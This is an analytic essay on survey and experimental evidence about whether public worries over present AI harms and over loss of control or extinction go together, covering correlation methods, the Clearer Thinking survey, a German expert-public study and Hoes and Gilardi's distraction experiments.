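# Do People Who Worry About AI Ethics Also Worry About AI Safety? The Survey Evidence

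## The claim of two camps and what a survey can show about it

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are already here. Software that screens borrowers or job applicants can treat one group worse than another, fake images and text spread easily, and firms replace workers with automated systems. Other harms may come later or never. The gravest is that people lose control of AI systems more capable than they are, and many or all people die as a result. Two fields of research grew out of these worries. Work on present harms is usually called AI ethics, and work on catastrophe is usually called AI safety or AI alignment, though alignment strictly means the problem of getting powerful systems to do what people want. Commentators often claim that the two fields also represent two kinds of people, who worry about different things and resent each other's worries. Surveys can test this claim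 by asking the same respondents about both kinds of harm.

### The two claims

The two-camp claim holds that people worried about AI divide into an ethics group and a safety group with different, even opposed, concerns. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, made an early, much-reposted version of this claim on the news site Vox. She described researchers on bias and data privacy and researchers on alignment as two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". She thought the fight unnecessary, and pointed out that climate scientists who study today's heat waves do not denounce colleagues who study the worst case. A few months later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, told a Texas audience that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics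 and AI safety*, calls the remark overly pointed but truer than one might wish. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) still describes "often opposing camps", while granting that they share some concerns.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, reject the claim as a "false binary". They argue that both groups think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, that both support many of the same regulations, and that members of each group disagree with one another about a great deal. They accept that the groups have one root difference. People on the alignment side think someone will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people on the ethics side mostly give that a negligible probability. The linguist Emily Bender, who is on the ethics side, argued in an essay reposted by OODA Loop that talk of a "schism" is ahistorical.

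Most of the hard evidence for a division comes from counting papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score about 3,500 papers from ethics conferences and safety groups on how much they engage with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and 32 papers as openly confrontational. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scale gives its lowest mark to any paper that never addresses the other field, so much of that 95.4% may be ordinary specialisation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. But their table also shows that 51.0% of authors with at least two papers had work matching keywords from both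 fields, although a single stray keyword was enough for an author to be labelled "mixed".

None of this shows what anyone worries about, because a researcher can spend a career on fairness in lending and still fear extinction from AI.

A separate claim, the distraction claim, is that attention to existential risk draws concern away from present harms. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI scientists and executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded in the magazine Undark that he thought the risk low and suspected that companies found a hypothetical threat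 easier to talk about than bias, surveillance or lost jobs. He wrote that society can in theory attend to both, but that in practice "money and attention are finite". In June 2023, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), published in Time, takes the opposite position, that one can believe in doomsday risks and still talk about present harms. According to Häggström, the disagreement depends on whether AI's social consequences compete for a fixed amount of attention. If they do, any attention safety gains, ethics loses. If alarm about one danger instead makes people care more about AI in general, total attention grows and ethics may get some of the increase. He is right to call this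 an empirical question, though he is not neutral, since he places himself mostly on the safety side. He also reports that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp.

### Which worries stand for which side

Sorting these worries by type of harm works better than labeling them "near-term" or "long-term". Bias will be around for decades, as Bristow and colleagues point out, and failures of control may do serious harm within a decade. Häggström wants to drop the terms because many forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive have shortened from decades to years. Ethics concerns are worries about harms already visible or close at hand: bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, job loss and concentrated power. Safety concerns are worries about losing control over advanced AI, or about it causing mass death, extinction or permanent human disempowerment.

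A survey measures a concern only as well as the item that represents it. *What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the Clearer Thinking website, used a list of sixteen worries in October 2025. Most are clearly ethics concerns, including misinformation and deepfakes, the elimination of jobs, bias and discrimination, inequality, scams, plagiarism of human work, and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Two come close to safety concerns: ceding more and more control to AIs, and superintelligence, which the list defines as AI that outperforms people in essentially all domains. Neither definition mentions anybody dying. A respondent could rate superintelligence as very worrying because she expects to lose her job to it, and her answer would be wrongly counted as a safety concern. Weaponised drones fall between the two groups, and the suffering of AIs belongs to neither.

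Other researchers name extinction explicitly and ask respondents for a probability or a level of priority. This removes the ambiguity about the harm but introduces another, because critics dispute how much weight these answers deserve.

### Three questions and the evidence for each

People on both sides of this argument tend to run three questions together.

A topline, the share of a whole sample that gives a certain answer, shows how many people hold each worry. In Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a poll of 1,519 people, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias.

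The two-camp claim is about whether the same people hold both worries, which depends on how each respondent's answers relate to each other. The usual summary of that relationship is a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive r means that people who score high on one question tend to score high on the other, and a negative r means that they tend to score low on it. An r of 0 means that the answers have no straight-line relationship, though they could be related in some other way.

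Only an experiment can cleanly test whether raising one worry lowers the other. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read about, say, extinction or something neutral, then compare how much the two groups worry about bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this design at the University of Zurich in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

A correlation cannot replace the experiment. Ratings of bias and catastrophe could correlate strongly because some people worry more than others about everything. If news about extinction then raised everyone's rating of catastrophe by one point and lowered everyone's rating of bias by one point, it would have distracted people from bias. The correlation would stay the same, though, because adding the same amount to everyone's rating of a risk does not affect it. Conversely, two groups could have no worries in common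 even if warnings had no effect on anyone's worries.

An experiment on individuals also covers only part of what Calo meant. He spoke of money as well as attention, and a questionnaire can't show where foundations send grants or how regulators spend their time. That requires records of funding, legislation and the like. Häggström cites an early study of such measures, which he thinks suggests a substantial net gain for AI ethics in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, though too much else happened that year to say what caused it.

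### What toplines leave open

If 60 out of 100 people worry about bias and 60 worry about catastrophe, anywhere from 20 to 60 of them could worry about both. The overlap must be at least 20 because the two groups add up to 120, which is 20 more than the number of people. The two headline figures are the same whatever the overlap.

For yes-or-no answers the correlation follows from a short formula. Write p for the share with one worry, q for the share with the other and b for the share with both. Then

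r = (b − pq) / √(p(1−p) · q(1−q))

The product pq is the overlap expected if the two worries were unrelated, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The numerator is therefore how far the share of people who hold both worries is above or below that. The denominator, here 0.24, scales this difference to between −1 and 1.

| Worry about both | Bias only | Catastrophe only | Neither | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −0.67 |
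| 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 |

A commentator who knew only the two figures of 60% could describe a society split into rival camps, as in the top row, or one in which everyone who worries about one thing also worries about the other, as in the bottom row. But even the top row has 20 people in both groups, because if two toplines add up to more than 100%, some people must hold both worries.

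When the overall percentages are very high, the bounds on overlap become tight. In the Verasight poll, 86% of respondents were concerned about misinformation and 81% about bias, so at least 67% were concerned about both. The correlation between the two yes-or-no answers must lie between about −0.20 and 0.83, which rules out a strong negative correlation. (Both are ethics concerns, but the arithmetic would be the same for any pair.) These bounds depend heavily on the pollster's cutoff, and "at least somewhat concerned" is a low one. Only 33% were extremely concerned about misinformation. If a similar share were extremely concerned about something else, the two groups might not overlap at all, so the very worried could form two separate camps even when more than 80% of respondents report each concern.

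To find out whether people who worry about AI ethics also worry about AI safety, a researcher needs each respondent's answers on both topics and a large enough sample. With 400 respondents, if the true correlation is zero, the measured correlation will usually fall between −0.10 and 0.10 by chance.

### What the form of the question does

Individual answers can still mislead, because the form of a question produces correlations of its own.

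A rating question lets respondents score each worry separately, so they can score all of them high. But ratings also reflect response style, which is a habit of answering unrelated to the subject, such as ticking "very concerned" all the way down a list or always choosing the middle. If such habits account for a fifth of the variation in every answer, two unrelated worries will correlate at 0.20. Ratings therefore bias the evidence against the two-camp claim. One good check is to compare correlations within each group of worries with correlations between the two groups, since a habit of ticking high boxes should raise all of them about equally. Another is to include a worry unrelated to AI and see whether it correlates with the AI worries as strongly as they correlate with each other.

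A forced-choice question tilts things the other way, and much harder. Suppose respondents must rank k worries. Each person hands out the same set of ranks, so each person's ranks add up to the same total, and a worry can move up only if others move down. Because the total never varies between people, the variances of the k ranks and all the covariances between them must sum to zero. When every worry's rank varies equally, that gives

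k + k(k−1) × (average r) = 0, so the average r = −1/(k−1)

When people rank a list of worries, the average correlation between two worries depends on the length of the list. It is −1 with two worries, −0.5 with three, −0.25 with five and about −0.07 with sixteen. These figures are exact if the ranks of all the worries vary equally, and approximately right otherwise. They hold whatever the respondents believe, and someone very worried about everything on the list may well give the same ranking as someone untroubled by any of it. Mostly negative correlations among five ranked worries are therefore not evidence that the concerns compete. Rankings are still of some use, because a pair that correlates well above −0.25 in a list of five does go together more than the rest. The same problem arises when researchers use ratings and subtract each person's average to remove response style, because each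 person's corrected scores then add up to zero.

When respondents may name only one worry, nobody can hold two. The overlap b is zero by design, and the formula above shrinks to

r = −√( pq / ((1−p)(1−q)) )

If 40% name bias as their top worry and 40% name catastrophe, r is −0.67, the same figure as in the top row of the table, but here it follows from the two percentages alone and doesn't show how people's worries are related. Ananya Karanam of University College London gives the example of a survey in which 11% of AI researchers said that malicious use worried them most and 3% named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI. By the formula, those two answers correlate at −0.06 whether the people in the 11% dismiss extinction or rank it a close second.

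### Factor analysis and latent class analysis

A dozen or more worries make too many pairs to read one by one (sixteen make 120), so researchers use methods that summarise them.

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying tendencies that could produce the correlations between all pairs of questions in a survey. Suppose a single tendency, a general unease about AI, lies behind every answer, and each question reflects it to a degree called its loading, between −1 and 1. The correlation between two questions should then equal the product of their loadings, so two questions with loadings of 0.7 should correlate at 0.49. If one tendency reproduces all the correlations well, one factor is enough. If ethics questions correlate with one another, and safety questions do too, but ethics questions barely correlate with safety questions, the analyst needs two. A factor is a pattern among questions, not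 a group of people. Two factors can correlate, as skill in mathematics and skill in reading do among schoolchildren, and then most people high on one are high on the other. A factor usually needs three or more questions to show up reliably, so a survey with a dozen ethics questions and two safety questions favours a single factor.

Latent class analysis assumes that the sample is a mixture of a few hidden types, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and that within a type the answers are unrelated. A computer finds the type sizes and answer probabilities that best fit the data, then works out how likely each respondent is to belong to each type. Suppose there are two types of equal size. If 90% of one type worry about bias and 10% about catastrophe, and the figures are reversed in the other, the toplines are 50% and 50%, and r is −0.64. If instead 90% of one type worry about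 each issue and 10% of the other do, the toplines are the same, but r is +0.64. With more than two questions, the method can tell these cases apart. However, it will find types even where none exist. If people differ only in how much they worry, along a smooth scale, the analysis divides them into low, middle and high worriers. Finding several classes is therefore not evidence for camps unless their profiles cross, meaning that one class worries more than another about bias but less about catastrophe, or the reverse.

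### What the two-camp claim predicts

"Different, even opposed" covers a strong claim and a weak one. In the strong version, caring about one kind of harm goes with dismissing the other. In the weak version the two concerns are merely separate. The rival view is that people have a general level of worry about AI, which raises or lowers everything together. For ratings, the predictions are these:

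| Method | Opposed camps | Separate concerns | General worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ethics and safety items | Clearly negative | Near zero, with positive correlations inside each group | Positive, nearly as high as inside each group |
| Factor analysis | Two factors that correlate negatively, or one with ethics and safety items at opposite ends | Two factors, nearly uncorrelated | One factor with every loading positive, or two that correlate strongly |
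| Latent class analysis | Two large classes with crossed profiles, few people high on both | Classes for ethics only, safety only, both and neither | Classes that differ in level, with parallel profiles |

Häggström's remark about which side complains about the other suggests a possibility missing from the table, that safety people mostly accept the ethics concerns while some ethics people reject the safety ones. If so, latent class analysis should find one class worried about both and another worried only about ethics, but hardly anyone worried only about catastrophe.

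If the distraction claim is true, people in an experiment who have just read about extinction will rate present harms as less worrying than people who have not. The claim implies nothing about any of these rows.

Who is in the sample matters as much as the method. Dropping people who worry about neither problem makes unrelated worries look opposed, though it seems natural because the two-camp claim concerns people who worry about AI. In the row of the first table where the worries are unrelated, 36 people hold both, 24 only one, 24 only the other, and 16 neither. Without the 16, the correlation among the remaining 84 is −0.40. Nobody's opinion has changed, but in this group anyone who does not worry about bias must worry about catastrophe. Surveys of activists, or of researchers who chose their field out of worry about AI, have this selection built in. So do impressions from social media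 or a conference stage, where people who worry about neither seldom appear.

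## Sixteen worries rated by 403 Americans

The Clearer Thinking study of October 2025 is a fairly direct test of whether the same people hold both kinds of worry, because every respondent rated every worry. Travis M. recruited 403 people in the United States through Positly, Clearer Thinking's recruitment platform, and showed them the sixteen worries one at a time in random order. Participants rated each worry on a five-level scale from "Not at all concerned" (0) to "Extremely concerned" (4).

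The study randomly assigned 200 participants to read a one-sentence definition of each worry and 203 to read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. The longer description matters most for superintelligence. The entry in the study's list mentions no harm, but all participants read a definition in which an AI far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". The 203 also read about an AI that takes over the planet's resources to make money, and about how a superintelligence that went off the rails "could mean the end of all life on earth", so the item is clearly a safety concern for them but vaguer for the other 200. The other item close to safety, ceding more and more control to AIs, is mild even in its long version, where the examples are advertising and video recommendations.

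The longer text raised the average rating by 0.14 on the five-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. Travis M. infers that vivid detail does not make people more worried. That may be true, but the comparison averages all sixteen worries, so it could hide a large effect on one of them. If the longer text had raised worry about superintelligence by a full point and left the others unchanged, the average would have risen by only 0.06.

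Misinformation worried people most, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Jobs came fourth, ceding control seventh, discrimination tenth and superintelligence thirteenth. AI suffering came last and was the only worry with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

### All 120 correlations are positive

Travis M. found a positive correlation between every pair of worries, with an average of 0.48. Each is statistically significant at p < 0.002, which requires a correlation of at least about 0.15 with 403 respondents. Worry about superintelligence therefore has a correlation of at least about 0.15 with worry about discrimination, jobs and misinformation. These correlations would be negative if caring about superintelligence went with dismissing present harms, so the strong version of the two-camp claim fails in this sample.

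A correlation of 0.48 is high for single survey questions, but it leaves plenty of exceptions. If ratings follow a bell curve, a person in the more worried half of the sample on one issue has about a 66% chance of being in the more worried half on another, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. About a third of the people who are more worried than most about discrimination would then be less worried than most about, say, jobs.

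Travis M. also ran a factor analysis and found one dominant factor accounting for about 50% of the variance. He offers this as a second statistical test of whether concerns rise and fall together, but it is nearly the same test. Each question contributes one unit of variance, so there are 16 units in all. If every pair correlates at r, the first factor takes 1 + 15r of them:

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 8.2 / 16 ≈ 0.51

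When the correlations are uneven, the first factor's share of the variance can be higher than this but not lower. The average correlation was therefore enough to predict a share of about half without running the analysis. The result is still informative because it describes a broad tendency to worry more or less about AI as a whole, and Travis M. reasonably uses each person's average rating to measure it. The median person averaged 2.63, and 75% averaged above 2.

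### Who worried more

Twelve traits, from age and income to religiosity, together explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern. Women worried slightly more than men (β = 0.25), and people who described themselves as spiritual worried slightly more than others (β = 0.12). Political views did not predict overall concern. Neither did self-rated knowledge of AI, even when Travis M. tested for a curved relationship in case worry rose or fell sharply at the top of the knowledge scale.

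More conservative people were less worried about inequality caused by AI (r = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = −0.16), but not about the other fourteen issues. More spiritual people were more worried about weaponised drones (0.25), romantic relationships with AIs (0.21), superintelligence (0.20) and AI suffering (0.16). Sixteen worries and twelve traits give 192 correlations, but chance alone would produce fewer than one this large on average, so most of these are probably real.

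The survey shows at most a trace of two camps. Progressives lean towards two classic ethics concerns and spiritual people towards superintelligence, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in an answer, while the common tendency to worry accounts for about half.

### Could it be a habit of answering?

The correlations might reflect response style. All sixteen questions use the same format and ask about bad things, so people who habitually tick high boxes could do so throughout. But to produce an average correlation of 0.48 on its own, response style would have to account for nearly half the variation in every answer, which seems like a lot. The results on politics also count a little against this explanation, because if people mostly ticked the same box on every question, a trait that went with less worry about inequality would go with less worry about everything.

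The habit raises all 120 correlations by roughly the same amount, so it cannot contribute more than the smallest of them unless the underlying opinions in that pair are negatively correlated. Suppose the smallest correlation is 0.20 and the habit accounts for all of it. If s is the share of variance due to habit and ρ is the correlation between the underlying opinions, the observed correlation is s + (1 − s)ρ. Setting this equal to 0.48 with s at 0.20 gives ρ = 0.35, so a good part of the general worry would remain.

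Researchers sometimes use a cruder check, Harman's one-factor test, in which they put all their questions into one factor analysis and become suspicious if the first factor explains more than half the variance. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey whose risk questions include human extinction, reports 37% and calls this suggestive but not definitive. The Clearer Thinking result is right at the threshold, since sixteen questions pass 50% once their average correlation reaches 0.47. But the test can't separate an answering habit from an opinion. Sixteen questions about AI worries should produce a large first factor if people really have a general level of worry, and the 37% comes from a survey that also asked about trust and regulation.

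An older survey may show signs of the habit itself. Gürkan and Suchow's *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) analysed the answers of 2,105 American adults to a Morning Consult poll from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The 62 questions included eighteen possible harms, among them racial and gender bias, lost jobs, misinformation and AI becoming uncontrollable. A method related to latent class analysis sorted the respondents into four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people, each sharing a set of typical answers.

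The group of 218 was consistently more negative about AI than the others, and the group of 166 was consistently more positive. The group of 504 was worried, yet believed AI was well regulated and trusted the bodies overseeing it. Gürkan and Suchow report no group that worried about bias but not about uncontrollable AI, or the reverse. The groups differ mostly in their overall level of concern.

For each of five main questions, the paper also reports the groups' typical answers to the most divisive item, on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The group of 218 scores between 0.01 and 0.04 on all five items, and the group of 166 between 0.89 and 0.97. The items cover very different subjects, such as losing personal interaction, automating factory jobs and trusting universities to set standards. People who strongly dislike or like everything to do with AI would answer this way,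 but so would people who tick the same end of the scale on every question. The two groups make up 18% of the sample, which is enough to push up correlations throughout.

Travis M. asked people to rate only worries, so in his data someone who worries about everything looks the same as someone who gives every question a high rating. Ratings of a few worries unrelated to AI would show how much of the common factor is general worry, and a few questions about AI's benefits would identify people who give high ratings whatever the question.

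### A second factor could be hiding behind the first

Response style probably doesn't overturn the main result. The choice of worries is a bigger problem for testing the weak version of the two-camp claim, which says only that the concerns are separate. At most two of the sixteen worries are close to safety, so the other fourteen can produce a dominant factor almost by themselves.

Suppose superintelligence and ceding control each correlate with the other fourteen worries at only 0.16, barely above the minimum. For the overall average to reach 0.48 despite those 28 pairs, the remaining 92 must average 0.58. The first factor would then explain about 54% of the variance and a second, made up of the two safety worries, about 9%. The chart of factors would still show one bar much taller than the rest, and every correlation would still be positive. So the study should find one dominant factor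 explaining roughly half the variance whether safety concerns are only loosely tied to ethics concerns or nearly as closely tied to them as ethics concerns are to each other.

We can separate these cases by averaging the row of correlations for superintelligence. If the average is near 0.48, superintelligence is one more thing that worried people worry about. If it is near 0.2, the weak version of the claim still holds. Calculating the average separately for the 203 people who read about the end of all life on earth would be better, and that sample is large enough to distinguish 0.48 from 0.2. A new survey could test the claim properly with four or five questions each on AI ethics and AI safety.

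Other questionnaires show that a hidden second factor is a real possibility. Psychologists often use the AI Anxiety Scale, which has 21 statements in four parts: anxiety about learning to use AI, about being replaced at work, about social and technical risks, and about humanlike machines. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a survey of university music students, the whole scale had a reliability of 0.952. Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1 and measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people. For k questions, it implies an average correlation of

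α / (k − α(k − 1)) = 0.952 / (21 − 0.952 × 20) ≈ 0.49

That is almost exactly the Clearer Thinking figure, yet a model with four factors fitted the students' answers acceptably. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* found the same four factors. None of them is specifically about catastrophe, so the scale does not test the two-camp claim. It does show that several distinct worries can have an average correlation near 0.5.

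Answers to a different list of questions can fit a single factor. In *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a scale of perceived AI threats on two samples of Chinese adults (654 and 1,483 people) and found that one factor fitted best.

### The people in the sample

With 403 respondents, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.55, so the sample is large enough to support the main result. But it is too small to reliably detect small groups. If 5% of the public formed a real ethics camp, the sample would contain about twenty of them. Even if all twenty were one standard deviation above average on discrimination and one below on superintelligence, they would lower a correlation of 0.48 only to about 0.41.

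The platform is a more reasonable worry, because people who sign up for online studies may differ from everyone else, and 74% of these participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. A larger survey from a different source is somewhat reassuring. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, using a commercial panel matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated eight prospects, including faked election material, phone scams, losing a job to AI, over-policing based on predictive software, and robots becoming conscious. The eight ratings had a reliability of 0.87, which by the same formula implies an average correlation of 0.46.

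Palm and colleagues also found that women and religious people worried somewhat more and that party made no difference, much as in the Clearer Thinking data. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT worried less, whereas Travis M. found no effect of self-rated knowledge, though using a chatbot is different from claiming to understand AI. None of the worries on their list is about catastrophe. The closest is conscious robots, which someone could find unsettling without expecting any harm from them. The survey is therefore evidence of a general worry about present and near-term harms in a more representative sample, but it adds almost nothing on safety.

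Neither survey provides much evidence about experts. Only ten of the 403 respondents called themselves experts, including four who said they were world-class, and in a sample of ten a correlation can easily reach 0.6 or −0.6 by chance. The two-camp claim was originally about researchers and advocates, and they could be split even if the public has a general worry factor.

### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

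*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covers many more topics, though this may not solve the problem of the short safety list. Its 71 short scenarios for the next ten years range from AI improving our health to AI destroying humanity. The survey covered 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110) and 119 academics working on AI. The academics were recruited through personal contacts and about 450 emails, and most worked in Germany. Only 57 rated themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and the rest as well-informed or as having basic knowledge.

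Each person rated fifteen randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, risk to themselves, usefulness and overall value. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but dropped that rating because the two sets of risk answers were so similar. They converted the six-point scales to a range of −100 to +100.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, academics | Risk, public | Risk, academics |
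|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13.0 | 66.7 | 38.2 | 62.3 |
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 61.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 |

On average, the academics thought it far more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups, and far less likely that it would escape control or destroy humanity. That makes them look like an ethics camp, but we can't tell from averages whether the academics who worried about favouritism were the ones who dismissed loss of control. The risk figures are also rough, because each person rated fifteen scenarios and about 25 academics rated each one, which leaves a margin of roughly 25 points either way. Respondents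 also seem to have mixed severity with probability, since both groups gave the end of humanity a lower risk rating than loss of control.

Brauner and colleagues publish two sets of correlations, one of which compares scenarios and so can't show whether people fall into camps. For this set, they average everyone's ratings of each scenario and test whether the scenarios rated riskier are also rated less useful. They are, with r = −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the academics. This correlation would still appear if all 1,100 people gave identical answers, because they could all agree that state surveillance is riskier and less useful than medical diagnosis. This set also can't be used to correlate worry about bias with worry about extinction, because each is only one of the 71 scenarios.

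The other set of correlations compares people, using each respondent's average across the fifteen risk ratings and average across the fifteen usefulness ratings. People who see more risk again tend to see less use, with r = −0.64 for the public but only −0.30 for the academics. This is the right kind of correlation for a question about people, but it relates risk to benefit, not one risk to another.

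Every scale had its high end on the right, so someone who habitually ticked towards the right would score high on both risk and usefulness and push the correlation between them up. The correlation of −0.64 means that this habit, if it exists, is much weaker than people's real attitudes to AI. The correlation was weaker among the academics, so a general attitude may not shape experts' answers as strongly as it shapes the public's.

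The study does not report how ratings of ethics scenarios and safety scenarios correlate across people. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so the chance that someone rated both scenarios in a given pair is (15 × 14) / (71 × 70), or about 4%. That leaves around 46 members of the public and five academics for each pair. Grouping the scenarios would help. About 430 members of the public should have rated at least one of three safety scenarios (destroying humanity, escaping control, seeing humans as a threat) and at least one of six ethics scenarios (destroying jobs, favouring certain groups, criminal misuse, surveillance of private life, dividing society, influence by an elite). Using the online data, a researcher could subtract each scenario's average and correlate the two groups of ratings, with enough people to tell a correlation of 0.4 from zero. The same analysis would include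 only about 46 academics, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

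## An experiment on whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi directly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from other worries about AI. They randomly assigned some participants to read news about an AI catastrophe and compared their answers with those of the other participants.

People who choose to follow news about extinction differ from people who don't. They may be more anxious, know more about AI, or tend to give higher ratings in general, and any of these could raise their ratings of bias. Randomly assigning participants to read different headlines gives each group about the same mix of people, so any difference between the groups' average answers must come from the headlines or from luck. Luck matters less with thousands of participants.

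### Five headlines and three ratings

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing each sample for gender and ideology. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, including the distraction claim for each experiment.

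Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Having the control group read nothing is a small weakness in the design, since reading any five stories about AI might make people think harder about it.

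In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They later decided that this *capability* question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the harm would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). In the third, they asked all three questions.

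### What the catastrophe headlines changed

The table gives the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for the catastrophe headlines. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and 0.00 means below 0.005. The adjusted P allows for the number of tests, because with 69 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, three or four would pass by luck alone.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
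|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability, catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
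| Likelihood, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the other seven changes are also positive, although only one of those six remains statistically significant after the adjustment. If extinction talk drew concern away from present harms, most of the seven should be negative.

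The exception is a drop larger than any of the gains. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The drop only just misses significance after adjustment, and Hoes and Gilardi call it a trend. Adjusting for many tests is normally the cautious choice because it guards against mistaking luck for an effect. But here the conclusion is that a bad effect is absent, and a stricter threshold makes that conclusion easier to reach.

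A better reason to discount the drop is that there was a small rise when a larger sample answered the same question in the third experiment. Still, the two results differ by 0.53 points, about two and a half times the margin expected from chance, so something other than chance may explain the gap. Half of the second sample was British. In addition, participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is −0.16, give or take 0.2, which is compatible with a small loss or none.

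A lower rating might not mean less concern, either. Someone who has just read about human extinction may rate biased hiring a 7 instead of an 8 by comparison, but care about it as much as before.

The third experiment puts a limit on how much distraction there could have been. The catastrophe rating rose by 0.31 on the ten-point scale. Based on the reported P values, the largest falls in present-harm ratings that fit the data are about 0.11 for capability and 0.18 for both likelihood and impact. So worry about present harms did not fall one for one as worry about catastrophe rose, though a fall half as large is just possible for likelihood and impact.

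### Present harms as the greater worry

The other main finding is that people thought present harms were more serious, whatever they had read. In the third experiment, all four groups, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated present harms as more likely within ten years. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

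Hoes and Gilardi conclude that respondents are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, but none of these three questions is about how concerned anyone is. Someone could reasonably think that biased software is nearly certain and that extinction has a 5% chance, and still worry more about extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, saying that the ratings show only that people find existential risk less likely. The ten-year limit also makes the ratings understate concern about extinction, because it leaves out the worries of anyone who expects trouble in twenty years.

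People in every group found present harms more likely than extinction and about as serious. The tie on seriousness is strange, because the death of everyone ought to outrank misinformation. Perhaps people who give most harms an 8 or a 9 have no room left on the scale to rate extinction much higher. They may also be factoring in how probable extinction is, as the German respondents seemed to when they rated the end of humanity as less risky than loss of control.

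The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, leaves out the tie and quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. The news site SciTechDaily repeated passages of the release word for word.

### The correlation that Hoes and Gilardi do not report

According to the same press release, people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible problems and "take both seriously". Hoes and Gilardi show that reading about one kind of harm doesn't reliably lower the average rating of the other, which is compatible with any pattern among individuals. They don't report that people who worry about extinction also worry more about bias, though that claim is easy to infer from the press release and is sometimes attached to the study.

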